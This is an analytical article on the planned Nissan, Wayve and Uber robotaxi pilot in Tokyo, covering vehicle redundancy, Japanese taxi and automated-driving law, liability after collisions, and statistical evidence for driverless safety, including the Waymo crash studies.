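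The electrical supply needs particular care because the other backups depend on it. A car's computers, steering and brake controllers usually run on a low-voltage circuit, separate from the large battery that drives the wheels. If the car had only one low-voltage supply, a short circuit could disable both brake units at once. A driverless car therefore needs two supplies, with a switch that disconnects a faulty one before it affects the other.

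The two Thor processors could back each other up, but Wayve hasn't explained how they divide the work. If each can run the whole driving network, the car can keep driving when one fails. If the network needs both, the remaining processor would have to run a simpler program that can at least stop the car.

Two processors that run the same network will probably make the same mistakes, such as taking a cyclist in dark clothes for a shadow. Using different types of sensors helps because radar or lidar may detect what the cameras miss, as long as the software gives their data enough weight.

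According to Wayve's release, "Nissan is developing a vehicle with fully redundant systems designed for robotaxi". The statement doesn't name the brakes, steering or power supply, and it's unclear whether the prototype already has these backup systems or a later version will. The pilot can begin either way, because the operator can press the brake pedal. But Nissan will have to make sure the backups are in place before the car runs without an operator, and it will probably have to show the authorities its evidence when it seeks approval for the vehicle.

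### How to stop safely

After a serious fault, a driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop where the danger to passengers and other people is as low as the situation allows. Sometimes the car should brake at once. But stopping a Leaf on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend is dangerous, so there it should keep going slowly until it can pull over.

After a fault, the car's options depend on which parts still work. If only one brake unit has failed, it could drive on to a quiet side street. If its forward cameras have failed, it may have to stop in its lane using data from the last few seconds before the failure. Once stopped, it has to switch on its hazard lights, keep itself from rolling on any slope, contact a control room and let the passengers out away from traffic.

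Staff in a control room can help decide what happens next, but they can't replace the second brake. A mobile connection might drop when the car needs to brake, and at 40 km/h even a half-second delay adds more than five metres to the stopping distance.

### The Level 2 version for private buyers

Nissan's other project with Wayve is ProPILOT, its driver-assistance system. The first version, from 2016, worked in a single motorway lane, and the second added support for several. The next is meant for city streets too. Nissan began demonstrating it in Ariya prototypes in central Tokyo in September 2025 (Nissan, 2025). *Nissan to integrate Wayve AI tech in next-gen ProPilot ADAS* (Awan, 2025) reports that by 10 December the two companies had signed definitive agreements to put it in production cars. These agreements are a firmer commitment than the memorandum behind the robotaxi.

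Nissan unveiled the new Elgrand on 17 July 2026 (News On Japan, *Nissan Unveils First New Elgrand in 16 Years*) and plans to give it the system first, by the end of fiscal 2027 in March 2028. North America and other markets will follow Japan, according to GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve*. Nissan wants AI driving technology in 90% of its models in the long term, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. In October it chose the French company Valeo as the main system supplier for the new ProPILOT, according to Leggett's *Valeo selected by Nissan as partner for ProPILOT* (2026).

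The ProPILOT cars and the robotaxi both use the Wayve AI Driver with cameras, radar and lidar, and Nissan's engineers have to connect the software to the steering and brakes in both. In ProPILOT, however, the lidar is part of Nissan's Ground Truth Perception technology, which could act as an independent check if it detects obstacles separately from Wayve's network. Wayve doesn't mention Ground Truth Perception in its description of the robotaxi, and describes the lidar as another source of information for the AI Driver.

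GreenFleet noted that both partners will be able to collect driving data from the cars Nissan sells. A large fleet of private cars would encounter far more unusual situations than a few taxis could, which is a good reason to develop the two products together. But the Tokyo pilot is expected to start before the first of these cars goes on sale, so it can't yet use their data.

Success with private buyers would not prove that ProPILOT's software could run a driverless taxi. Nissan warns that drivers using ProPILOT may have to take over immediately. If the system needed such help once every 1,000 kilometres, someone who drives 8,000 kilometres a year would take over eight times and might still be happy with the car. A fleet of 100 robotaxis that each drove 200 kilometres a day would need help 20 times a day, with no driver to take over.

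Private owners can also switch the system off where they don't trust it, so its mileage will include fewer of the hardest streets, while a robotaxi has to handle every street on the routes it accepts. However well the software drives with a human as the backup, its record can't show that a second brake unit works. Poor results would be more informative, since software that often needs help in a private car is not ready to drive a taxi alone.

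### Nissan's own vans in Yokohama

Nissan has been testing automated taxis and shuttles since fiscal 2017, well before it announced the robotaxi project with Wayve. In March 2025 it demonstrated a Serena in Yokohama with nobody in the driver's seat. A safety worker sat in the passenger seat with an emergency stop button, and staff at headquarters were ready to take control remotely, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. (JST's article gives each van 29 cameras, but 29 is Nissan's total for cameras, radars and lidars together.)

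The test still counted as Level 2, although the van had to rely more on its own equipment than a car with someone at the wheel does. A person with a stop button can't steer, so if the steering fails, the van has to keep itself on course while it stops. Nissan added an immediate-stop function and redundancy for the demonstration, as ZigWheels' *Nissan’s minivan with self-driving tech fielded in ‘complex urban environment’* reported.

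Nissan engineer Takeshi Kimura argued that carmakers are better placed to integrate self-driving technology because monitoring its sensors and computers requires an understanding of the whole car, according to Value the Markets' *Japan's Nissan tests driverless vehicles in city streets*. The argument suits a carmaker, but the need to handle brake failures supports it, since Wayve can't add a second brake unit through an update to its driving model.

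Nissan's first longer trial with the public was scheduled for 27 November 2025 to 30 January 2026. Five Serenas, each with a safety driver and room for three passengers, were to run between 26 stops in central Yokohama, according to the joint release that Automotive World published. About 300 people could sign up for free rides. The company BOLDLY supplied the remote monitoring system, Premier Aid handled on-board monitoring and help for passengers, and the railway company Keikyu worked on how a transport operator would run the service.

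The timetable allowed for 29 days of service from 8:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., or at most about 1,090 hours across the five vans. All of those hours were in daylight, but a Tokyo taxi service also has to work at night.

In January 2026 Nissan also scheduled a five-day trial in Kobe, using a Leaf. It was to carry up to two passengers on a 20-minute loop past sake breweries, according to Popov of EVMagz. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that this Leaf used Nissan's own self-driving technology, so it was a different car from the Wayve prototype.

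The trials grew in the autumn. Nissan planned to run ten self-driving cars at once in Yokohama, with the telecoms company KDDI testing the remote-monitoring connections from 1 to 30 October, according to ケータイ Watch's *みなとみらいで自動運転車10台、KDDIが遠隔監視の通信品質を検証* (2026). Nissan is also bringing Level 2 Serenas to Kobe, where passengers will book by smartphone and staff in Yokohama will monitor the vans in both cities, according to Automotive Business' *Nissan expande serviço de carros autônomos no Japão* (2026). Paid rides in Kobe are due in 2027 and a full commercial service by 2030.

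Nissan wants dozens of driverless vehicles in at least two cities in fiscal 2027 and about 100 vehicles by fiscal 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expanding to a Fleet of 100 Vehicles by 2029*. Moplus, a company that Nissan and Mitsubishi Corporation set up with equal investments, will run the business. Electric Cars Report described an earlier plan to operate in three to four municipalities in fiscal 2027, after tests with 20 vehicles. Nissan has since lowered its minimum from three to two, though it could still operate in three or four.

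The Serena programme and the partnership with Wayve are separate routes to a driverless service. Nissan describes the Serena vans' driving system as its own technology and plans to offer the service to local governments and transport operators short of drivers. The Tokyo project uses Wayve's software and finds passengers through Uber. A good record for the vans in Yokohama therefore wouldn't show that Wayve's software can drive safely in Tokyo.

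The vehicle engineering is easier to transfer. Nissan says the Serena's hardware can handle breakdowns of the automated system and is suitable for remote operation and for passengers getting in and out without staff. The robotaxi Leaf will need all of these abilities once it runs without a safety operator. Nissan could reuse parts of that design and what its staff in Yokohama have learned about monitoring several cars at once, but it has not announced that it will.

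## Who runs the taxis, and what does Japanese law require?

Hinomaru Kotsu will run the taxis in the Tokyo pilot, because only authorised carriers may sell rides in Japan and Hinomaru is the project's licensed taxi company. According to Webull, it is the core of a group with a 76-year history in taxis and hired cars. In August and September 2018, Hinomaru and the Tokyo robotics company ZMP sold rides in an automated car between Otemachi and Roppongi, in central Tokyo, for 1,500 yen a trip. As in the current pilot, a driver sat at the wheel.

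When a passenger orders a ride, Uber's matching system picks the car. If it picks a robotaxi, a Nissan Leaf comes from a Hinomaru depot, where staff have charged, cleaned and inspected it. They have also checked the safety operator, since taxi companies must hold a roll call before each shift that includes a breath test for alcohol. Wayve's software drives the car to the passenger and on to the destination, while the safety operator, a Hinomaru driver, watches the road. After the ride, Hinomaru gets the car ready for the next shift.

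Hinomaru will also handle operation management, according to Travel Voice's *Uber Japan selects Hinomaru Taxi as an operation management*. Japanese law requires each taxi depot to have a qualified operation manager who is responsible for safe operation. One manager is enough for up to 39 cars, and a depot needs another for every 40 cars after that.

Uber has not announced a fare. The transport ministry regulates taxi fares, but an app's booking fee is covered by the Travel Agency Act, not the fare rules, according to 交通政策審議会's *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025), a report by a working group of the ministry's advisory council. Passengers may find it hard to tell the fee from the fare. The working group expected driverless taxis to make this problem more pressing, because passengers will probably have to book and pay by app. It called for a review of how the two sets of rules fit together.

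The partners have not said who will own the cars, install Wayve's updates or store the camera recordings. These arrangements could matter in a dispute over a collision.

### Why Uber needs a taxi company

Anyone who carries passengers by car for money in Japan needs permission under the Road Transportation Act of 1951. A taxi company has to show that it has suitable cars, garages, insurance and funds. Once licensed, it must limit its drivers' hours and inspect its cars every three months. Its drivers also need a special class of driving licence. The rules make one company responsible for both the car and the driver, so passengers don't have to judge either for themselves.

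Japanese law kept Uber from bringing its American service, in which people carry passengers in their own cars, to Japanese cities. Uber tried such a service in Fukuoka in February 2015. Passengers rode free and Uber paid the drivers, officially for data about their trips. The transport ministry thought this was probably an unlicensed taxi service and told Uber to stop, which it did the following month. In 2016 Uber supplied its app to a non-profit group in Kyotango, a rural area with few taxis, where an exemption lets residents drive passengers for a fee. In the cities, Uber became a booking service for taxi companies, including Hinomaru, which it later chose for the pilot.

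Since April 2024, Japan has allowed a limited form of ride-sharing in cities. People with an ordinary driving licence may carry passengers in their own cars, but only at places and times where the ministry finds a shortage of taxis, such as weekday mornings in central Tokyo. A taxi company manages the drivers and is responsible for their safety. Uber can take bookings but can't run the service.

A 2026 law on regional transport did not change this. The government wanted local authorities to organise buses, taxis and municipal ride-sharing where services have disappeared, according to the transport ministry's announcement of the bill, *「地域公共交通の活性化及び再生に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案」を閣議決定* (国土交通省, 2026). *福祉・介護 MaaS からみた改正地域交通法と道路運送法*, by the lawyers 大門 and 乾 (2026), points out that the new act does not change the limits on who may register to offer such rides in private cars and what they may charge. Uber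 therefore still needs a taxi company in Tokyo, even for driverless taxis.

### With a safety operator at the wheel

In the first stage of the pilot, the Hinomaru driver will legally be the driver, regardless of what the software is doing. In May 2016, the National Police Agency (警察庁) issued guidelines that cover this kind of trial on public roads. The agency assumed that software under development may not always obey traffic law. The test driver must therefore step in during emergencies, after a failure and when the system reaches its limits, according to the agency's *規制改革実施計画（令和２年７月17日）に対する現在の取組状況* (2020). The driver has to sit in the driver's seat, watch the traffic the whole time and obey the same rules as any other motorist.

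A trial that follows the guidelines in a car with normal steering and brakes needs no police permit, according to *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について*, a slide presentation by the head of the agency's automated-driving office (成富, 2025). The car must also meet Japan's ordinary vehicle safety standards or have an exemption from the ones it fails.

As the companies describe it, the Tokyo pilot fits these terms. It could therefore begin without any announcement of a police permit, and the lack of one is not evidence of a delay. The talks with the authorities that the partners announced in March may be a precaution rather than an application for a permit.

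The guidelines cover how the car drives, whether or not passengers pay. If they do pay, the taxi rules also apply, so Hinomaru would need to register the Leafs as taxis and use drivers with the special licence, which is routine for a company with a taxi fleet.

If Hinomaru moved the operator to the passenger seat, as Nissan did in Yokohama, or to a control room, the companies would probably need a road-use permit from the local police. Applicants have to show, among other things, that the car has passed a check of its automated driving on public roads and that the people supervising it have the right training and licences. These requirements appear in 農林水産省's *ロボット農機の公道走行に関する制度の整備状況について* (2025), a government guide to robot farm machines, which fall under the same trial rules.

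Police attach conditions to these permits because the tests can endanger other road users, according to a circular in 広島県警察's *自動運転等の公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いの改正について* (2024). The permits cover experiments, so the partners would need a different permit to run a regular taxi service with no driver.

### A permit to drive with nobody at the wheel

Since April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has allowed "specified automated operation", which corresponds to Level 4. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian board that oversees the local police. If a route crosses a prefectural border, both commissions must approve it. For example, a driverless Leaf going from Shinjuku to Tokyo Disneyland would need approval from Chiba's commission as well as Tokyo's, because the park is in Chiba.

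The commission applies five tests. The car must be able to drive itself, and the operation must stay within the conditions set for the car. The operator must be likely to carry out its legal duties reliably. The service must not seriously obstruct other traffic, and it must carry people or goods in a way that benefits local residents. The commission must consult the heads of the municipalities along the route on this last test, which in central Tokyo means the ward mayors.

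Applicants must submit an operating plan, and the police agency (警察庁) requires specific answers in its guide to writing one, *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024). The plan must identify each car and show the route on a map. "Daytime" is too vague for the hours of service, but a timetable is acceptable. "Not in bad weather" is also too vague, but an applicant could exclude rain or fog so heavy that the car can't detect the traffic around it. The plan must also cover staff training, the control room and the response to a breakdown or collision.

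This suits a bus better than a taxi. The guide gives no example of a car that chooses a new route for each passenger. An applicant could presumably mark every street in a district and give opening hours instead of a timetable, but the commission would decide whether to accept that. A permit tied to mapped routes would impose a geofence even if Wayve's software doesn't need one.

It would also slow expansion. The operator needs the commission's approval again to add streets or cars, though it only has to notify the commission in advance to replace a car. Tokushima prefecture's *審査基準・処分基準* (2023), which follows a national model, sets a standard processing time of 45 days for a new permit or a change. If Hinomaru extended its area eight times, one application after another, the reviews alone would take about a year.

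A commission can suspend or revoke a permit. Revocation in one prefecture bars the operator from getting a permit anywhere in Japan for five years. A company running robotaxis in several cities would therefore risk its plans for all of them by breaking the rules in one.

### Who watches an empty car?

Each driverless operation must have a supervisor, either in the car or in a control room. A supervisor in a control room needs live video of the road on all sides and of the cabin, along with sound and the car's position. The supervisor must also be able to speak to the passengers and to people outside. The equipment must record all this, resist hacking and raise an alarm if the connection fails.

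The supervisor does not have to drive by remote control, and needs a driving licence only if the plan calls for them to drive the car after the automated operation ends. The act requires them to check that the monitoring equipment works and to end the operation at once if it doesn't, but not to watch the road constantly and brake for hazards.

If the car stops or crashes, the supervisor must also check whether it is blocking an ambulance, standing on a level crossing or parked illegally. After a collision, they must call the fire service (which runs Japan's ambulances), send staff to the scene and report to the police. Reviewers check how long those staff would take to reach any point on the route. Hinomaru could use its depots and drivers for this, while a company with only a control room would have to find people and standby bases across the city.

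The police guide sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor, so a commission has to judge from the plan whether the staff could cope. The government wants one person to watch several cars, and eventually dozens, according to its mobility roadmap, デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (July 2026). If every driverless taxi needed its own supervisor, the service would save little labour.

### Approving the car and sharing the work

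To get a permit, the operator first needs a car that the transport ministry has approved for automated driving. Parliament added automated driving systems to the vehicle safety law in 2019. While the system is on, it must keep passengers safe and not endanger other traffic. The ministry also sets the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as place, speed and weather, which are in effect the legal version of the operational design domain. The operator must attach these conditions to its permit application.

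In 2024 the ministry published guidelines on how safe such a car should be. The advisory council, 交通政策審議会, wants the guidelines to require that the car obey traffic law and cause no collision as long as other road users also obey the law. If others break it, the car should avoid a collision where it can, or otherwise reduce the harm. The benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver, a phrase the council asked to have defined more exactly.

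Wayve's software could be hard to judge by this standard. In its July plan, the government hoped for several thousand vehicles with end-to-end systems by 2030, but said Japan still had to establish methods for assessing the safety of AI.

Software updates are another problem, because since 2020 companies have needed the ministry's permission to send out certain changes that could make a car unsafe if badly made. If each of Wayve's monthly updates needed a full review before it reached the Leaf, the taxis would fall behind Wayve's other cars, or the company would have to update them less often.

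The operator's permit does not replace the taxi licence. A copy of the taxi licence application can serve as evidence that the service would benefit local people. The taxi company must also assign staff, in the car or remotely, to do the parts of a taxi driver's job that don't involve driving, such as helping passengers after a collision.

Hinomaru could apply for the permit itself or contract another company that holds one to run the cars, even if that company has no taxi licence. The transport ministry set the terms for such contracts in a notice of 31 March 2025. The contractor must report to the taxi company every day and follow its safety instructions in an emergency. The taxi company must hold the roll call for the contractor's staff who look after passengers. It remains responsible to passengers and can lose its licence if the service breaks the law.

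The notice would allow Uber, Nissan or Wayve to run the control room while Hinomaru remained the carrier. None of the partners has said which of them would apply for the permit.

### Reforms and targets

In *自動運転タクシーの実装に向けたロードマップ*, the transport ministry had expected robotaxis in 2026. By July 2026, the government was reporting that some companies aimed to start in fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027. Several changes the ministry had planned for robotaxis were still unfinished.

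| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Permits for driving without a driver | In force since April 2023 |
| Terms for contracting out the running of driverless taxis | In force since 31 March 2025 |
| Number of operation managers for driverless taxis judged case by case | Proposed in May 2025, needs an amended ordinance |
| Vehicle standards for cars with no steering wheel or pedals | Revision proposed in May 2025 |
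| Accident investigators with legal powers | Still to be set up in July 2026 |
| Criminal responsibility after a driverless crash | Under study by the Justice Ministry in November 2025 |

The advisory council proposed the changes dated May 2025. The last entry comes from *自動運転の普及・拡大に向けた取組みについて*, by transport ministry official 家邉 (2025). The rules for cars without a steering wheel matter less to this project than to others, as long as Nissan keeps the controls in the Leaf.

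The government's targets for driverless services far exceed the number of permits granted. In 2024 it was aiming for about 50 sites around fiscal 2025 and at least 100 by fiscal 2027, according to 国土交通省's *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024). The reviews for a single service had been taking about 11 months, so the ministry and the police promised to speed them up.

Police had granted seven permits by early 2025, according to 国家公安委員会's *警察における取組について*, and 12 by May 2026, including one for Ota ward in Tokyo. More than 60 places held trials in fiscal 2025, so the first target seems to have been met only if supervised tests count. In January 2026 the cabinet set another target of 10,000 automated service vehicles by 2030. One permit can cover many cars, but デジタル社会推進会議 acknowledged that many existing projects had run only briefly or in small areas.

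### A collision with an operator on board

Say the Leaf pulls out to pass a parked van and hits an oncoming cyclist, who breaks a leg. The cyclist's medical bills, lost pay and suffering come to 10 million yen.

If one of the taxis injured a cyclist, Hinomaru would probably have to pay. Under Japan's car liability law, whoever controls a car's operation and benefits from it must compensate anyone the car injures. Hinomaru could avoid paying only by proving that it and its driver took due care, that the cyclist or another third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. Even if the cyclist had ridden through a red light, Hinomaru would still have to show that nothing was wrong with the car. If it couldn't, a court could still reduce the payment to reflect the cyclist's share of the blame. If that share were 20% and the damages were 10 million yen, Hinomaru would owe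 8 million yen.

If a taxi hit and injured a cyclist, the safety operator would have to stop, help the cyclist and call the police, like any driver. Prosecutors could charge the operator with negligent driving causing injury, which carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to a million yen. They would have to show that a careful person could have prevented the collision. That would be easy if the operator was looking at a phone. If the car swerved half a second before the collision, the operator may have had no time to react, and a conviction would be unlikely.

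Nissan could be liable under the Product Liability Act if a defect in the car caused the injury. The act covers physical goods and not software by itself, but a car's software can make the car defective. A claim under the act would therefore be easier to bring against Nissan than against Wayve. To sue Wayve directly, the cyclist would probably have to prove negligence, which is difficult without access to the company's code and test records. Hinomaru's insurer could also pay the cyclist, then try to recover the money from Nissan or Wayve. Much would depend on the contracts between the companies, which they have not published.

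Uber looks the least exposed, because it matches passengers with cars and does not operate the cars. This could change if Uber owned the cars or directed how they were run.

### The same collision with an empty seat

The cyclist's claim would hardly change. The advisory council concluded in 2025 that the taxi company remains liable under the car liability law even when a contractor runs the driverless cars. The contractor is normally not liable under that law unless it uses a car without permission. Both may still be liable for negligence under general law, and their contract must then make each responsible for the full amount. The passenger would not be liable, because they don't control the car or profit from the ride.

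But for Hinomaru, taking care would now include making sure that someone updated the software and map data, repaired the car and checked the monitoring equipment. If a contractor had skipped an update, Hinomaru could not claim to have been careful. The car must also stay safe when outside data is wrong or the connection drops, or it may count as defective. These rules help the cyclist, who can claim from a Japanese taxi company without having to find the fault in a neural network.

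Hinomaru's insurer would have to find the fault if it wanted to recover the 10 million yen from Nissan or Wayve. It would need the car's recordings and probably Wayve's help to interpret them. In 2018, government advisers recommended making such claims against manufacturers workable in practice.

A committee at ITARDA, a traffic accident research institute, currently investigates automated car crashes, but it relies on voluntary cooperation. By May 2025 it had completed one investigation, and in at least one case it had been unable to question everyone properly. The council suggested giving the job to an independent body like the Japan Transport Safety Board, which can demand evidence and keeps its investigations separate from efforts to assign blame. Investigators would reach foreign companies such as Wayve through their Japanese partners.

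The proposed investigations would cover deaths, serious injuries and dangerous violations such as running a red light, but only at Level 3 and above. If the authorities treat the supervised rides in the Tokyo pilot's first stage as Level 2, a crash during that stage might not be covered, and the public might not find out what the partners learned from it.

Criminal responsibility is even less certain, because there is no driver to charge. If the supervisor ignored a failed video link or didn't call an ambulance, prosecutors could consider that person's conduct. If the supervisor made no mistake and the software misjudged the gap, they would have to look at the people who built, tested or approved it. In a team of hundreds, it would be hard to find one person whose carelessness caused the crash. Japan has not yet settled how its criminal law should apply to such a crash, though developers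 want to know what they could go to prison for and victims' families may expect someone to stand trial.

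## How could anyone know that the cars are safe without a driver?

The closest evidence comes from London, where Wayve and Uber have offered supervised rides since 3 September 2026. Wayve says the service uses electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es and covers the whole city except the airports. Passengers pay the normal fare and can switch to a conventional car before the robotaxi arrives. At the launch, Wayve and Uber said more than 140,000 people had asked Uber for a better chance of getting a robotaxi.

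Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver has to sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible. Britain has had a separate permit for driverless trials since 15 May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process.

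In the three months since the launch, neither company appears to have published the number of trips, the distance driven, or any interventions or collisions. Journalists have described a few rides. According to Popa, Olivia Solon of Bloomberg rode on a wet morning with a driver whose hands hovered over the steering wheel.

Another journalist's ride went past a demonstration outside Parliament and through roadworks, and the car correctly went ahead when a cyclist waved it on at a mini roundabout. On a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van seemed to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded and the safety operator took over. Wayve later said that the takeover was the operator's own decision and that it was confident the system would have coped, according to Arise News' *Uber, Wayve Launch London’s First Robotaxi Service*. Wayve may be right, but nobody could see what the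 car would have done after the operator took over.

### From London to Tokyo

The Mach-E has six cameras and radar, according to newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026), but no lidar, according to Ctrl Alt Refuel's *The Future Arrives*. The Leaf prototype also has a forward-facing lidar, and its brakes, steering and computer differ from the Mach-E's. A fault in the Leaf's version of the software might therefore never appear in the Mach-Es in London.

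London and Tokyo also differ in their streets and operators. Wayve has trained its software on London's roads since 2018 but has tested in Japan only since early 2025. Wayve's own safety drivers supervise the cars in London, while Hinomaru's taxi drivers will supervise them in Tokyo. If the two groups take the wheel at different moments, a comparison of their interventions will partly reflect differences between the drivers rather than in how well the software drives.

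Some of the London experience should still be useful, because traffic keeps left in both cities and both have narrow streets full of pedestrians and cyclists. Kendall told CBS News, in *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco. Serious trouble with cyclists in London would be a good reason to look for the same weakness in Tokyo, but good results there would be weaker evidence that the cars are safe in Tokyo. Siddartha Khastgir, the safety professor, similarly warned in the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments* that nobody can assume technology tested elsewhere is ready for London.

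### What a clean record measures

Khastgir thinks the immediate value of the supervised stage is the safety evidence it can produce. The amount of evidence depends on what the companies record, because crashes alone provide little information about the software.

Say the software, left alone, would cause h injury crashes per million kilometres, and the safety operator fails to prevent a share m of them. The crash rate that everyone sees is then:

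observed rate = h × m

If the car would crash 4 times per million kilometres without an operator (h = 4), and the operator prevents 95% of those crashes, the observed rate is 0.2 per million kilometres. That is about half the Japanese average for human drivers, even though the car without the operator would crash at about ten times that average. Many other combinations of operator and software would produce the same observed rate.

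Operators also deal with problems that never show up as near-crashes. Khastgir told Arise News that human drivers sometimes mount the kerb to let an ambulance through, which is not strictly legal, and asked how a self-driving car would respond. A Hinomaru driver would probably take the wheel when the siren sounded, so the companies would not learn how the car handles the situation without a driver.

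### People are poor at watching machines

The value of m can also change during a shift. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A safety operator has a similar task, which gets duller as the software improves.

A safety driver can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. An obstacle then appeared in their lane, and the car did not react. Twenty-one of them hit it while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. They were not professional safety operators, whom employers can train and monitor, but a taxi driver who has watched the software handle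 hundreds of parked vans has similar reasons to expect it to handle the next one.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing Uber's own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the system to delay hard braking by one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

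The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named this distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which sold its self-driving division in 2020.

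Tokyo's pilot will also have one person in the front of each car. Cameras that check where the operator is looking, short shifts and regular breaks would all help, but the partners have not said which they will use. Without such records, outsiders cannot estimate m.

### How many kilometres are enough?

Now take the operator out, and assume that the companies simply count injury crashes. If a car has λ injury crashes per kilometre on average, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). A statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = 3.00, so the upper limit on the rate is:

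λ = 3 / n

The partners have not announced the size of their fleet, but 15 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day, for example, would cover about 1.1 million kilometres in a year. If none of them had an injury crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on their injury crash rate would be 2.7 per million kilometres.

Japanese police recorded 290,895 crashes with deaths or injuries in 2024, and the country's vehicles travel roughly 700 billion kilometres a year. The national average is therefore about 0.4 such crashes per million kilometres. Even if the robotaxis went a year without such a crash, their true rate could still be nearly seven times that average. A crash-free year would be unremarkable, because average human drivers covering the same distance would have a 64% chance of the same result, and drivers twice as dangerous would have a 42% chance.

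The fleet would need to drive 7.5 million kilometres without an injury crash to bring the upper limit down to 0.4. Each injury crash would increase the distance needed, even if another driver caused it.

| Injury crashes so far | Distance needed to show parity | Time with 15 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 million km | 7 years |
| 1 | 11.9 million km | 11 years |
| 2 | 15.7 million km | 14 years |
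| 3 | 19.4 million km | 18 years |

A good system could easily fail the zero-crash test. If the software had half the human crash rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 7.5 million kilometres without an injury crash, so its makers should expect to need one of the longer distances. Deaths are far too rare to use as a measure at this scale. Japan has about one road death per 260 million kilometres, so a fleet of 15 cars would have to drive for about 720 years without a death to show that it matched that rate.

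The benchmark is rough. It counts each crash once, but a crash often involves two vehicles, and both vehicles' kilometres count towards the total distance. If the average injury crash involved 1.5 motor vehicles, a typical vehicle would be in 0.6 injury crashes per million kilometres, and the distance would fall to 5 million kilometres. The national average also includes country roads and motorways, which a central Tokyo taxi rarely uses. The fairest comparison would be with ordinary taxis on the same streets at the same hours. Hinomaru must have these figures for its own fleet, but it has not published them for this purpose.

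A larger fleet would collect kilometres faster, and 500 cars could cover 7.5 million in 75 days. But the calculation also depends on the crash rate staying the same throughout, and Wayve updates its model every month. Fifteen cars would cover only about 91,000 kilometres with each version. Most updates probably improve the software, so it would be unreasonable to restart the count every month, but an update can also introduce a new fault. Somebody therefore has to show that kilometres driven with earlier versions are still valid evidence for the current one.

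### Waymo's record without drivers

Waymo has driven far enough without anyone at the wheel for its crash rate to be meaningfully compared with that of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, on 23 July 2026. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

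The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They found 89 involving Waymo cars and excluded 25 that happened while someone was supervising, Carrier Management (2026) reported. That left 64 in almost 50 million driverless miles, or 80 million kilometres. For human drivers, the comparison figure was 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles in the same four cities, excluding motorways, according to Collision Repair Mag.

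At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. Allowing for chance, its total could plausibly have been anywhere from about 49 to 82, or 60% to 76% fewer. So luck can't explain the result, although a poor choice of which crashes to count could still distort it. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, according to Streetsblog USA (2026).

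The results by city vary more. Phoenix had the largest reduction in crashes per mile, at 76%, and Los Angeles came close with 71%, but San Francisco managed only 35%. In Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but its cars had driven only 555,000 miles there. If Austin's human drivers crash about as often as those in the whole sample, the Austin result comes from two or three crashes.

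By June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a driver in five areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries against an expected 169, probably in part because a careful car can still be hit from behind.

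To get the human rate, Waymo uses police records, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. That assumption helps Waymo only slightly, since the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

Safety estimates can depend heavily on the method used. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures cover different kinds of crash and different periods, so both may be correct. Streetsblog USA suggests that the IIHS figure may be low because crashes aren't consistently classified as reportable. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, but human drivers may not report a dented bumper, so the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported.

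Insurance claims avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. In an earlier study covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with the newest human-driven cars, many of which can brake automatically, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

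Streetsblog also complains that human drivers are far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or texting, as IIHS president David Harkey also pointed out. A Tokyo taxi driver has passed a breath test before the shift, so replacing that driver with software only as safe as the average motorist could make taxis more dangerous.

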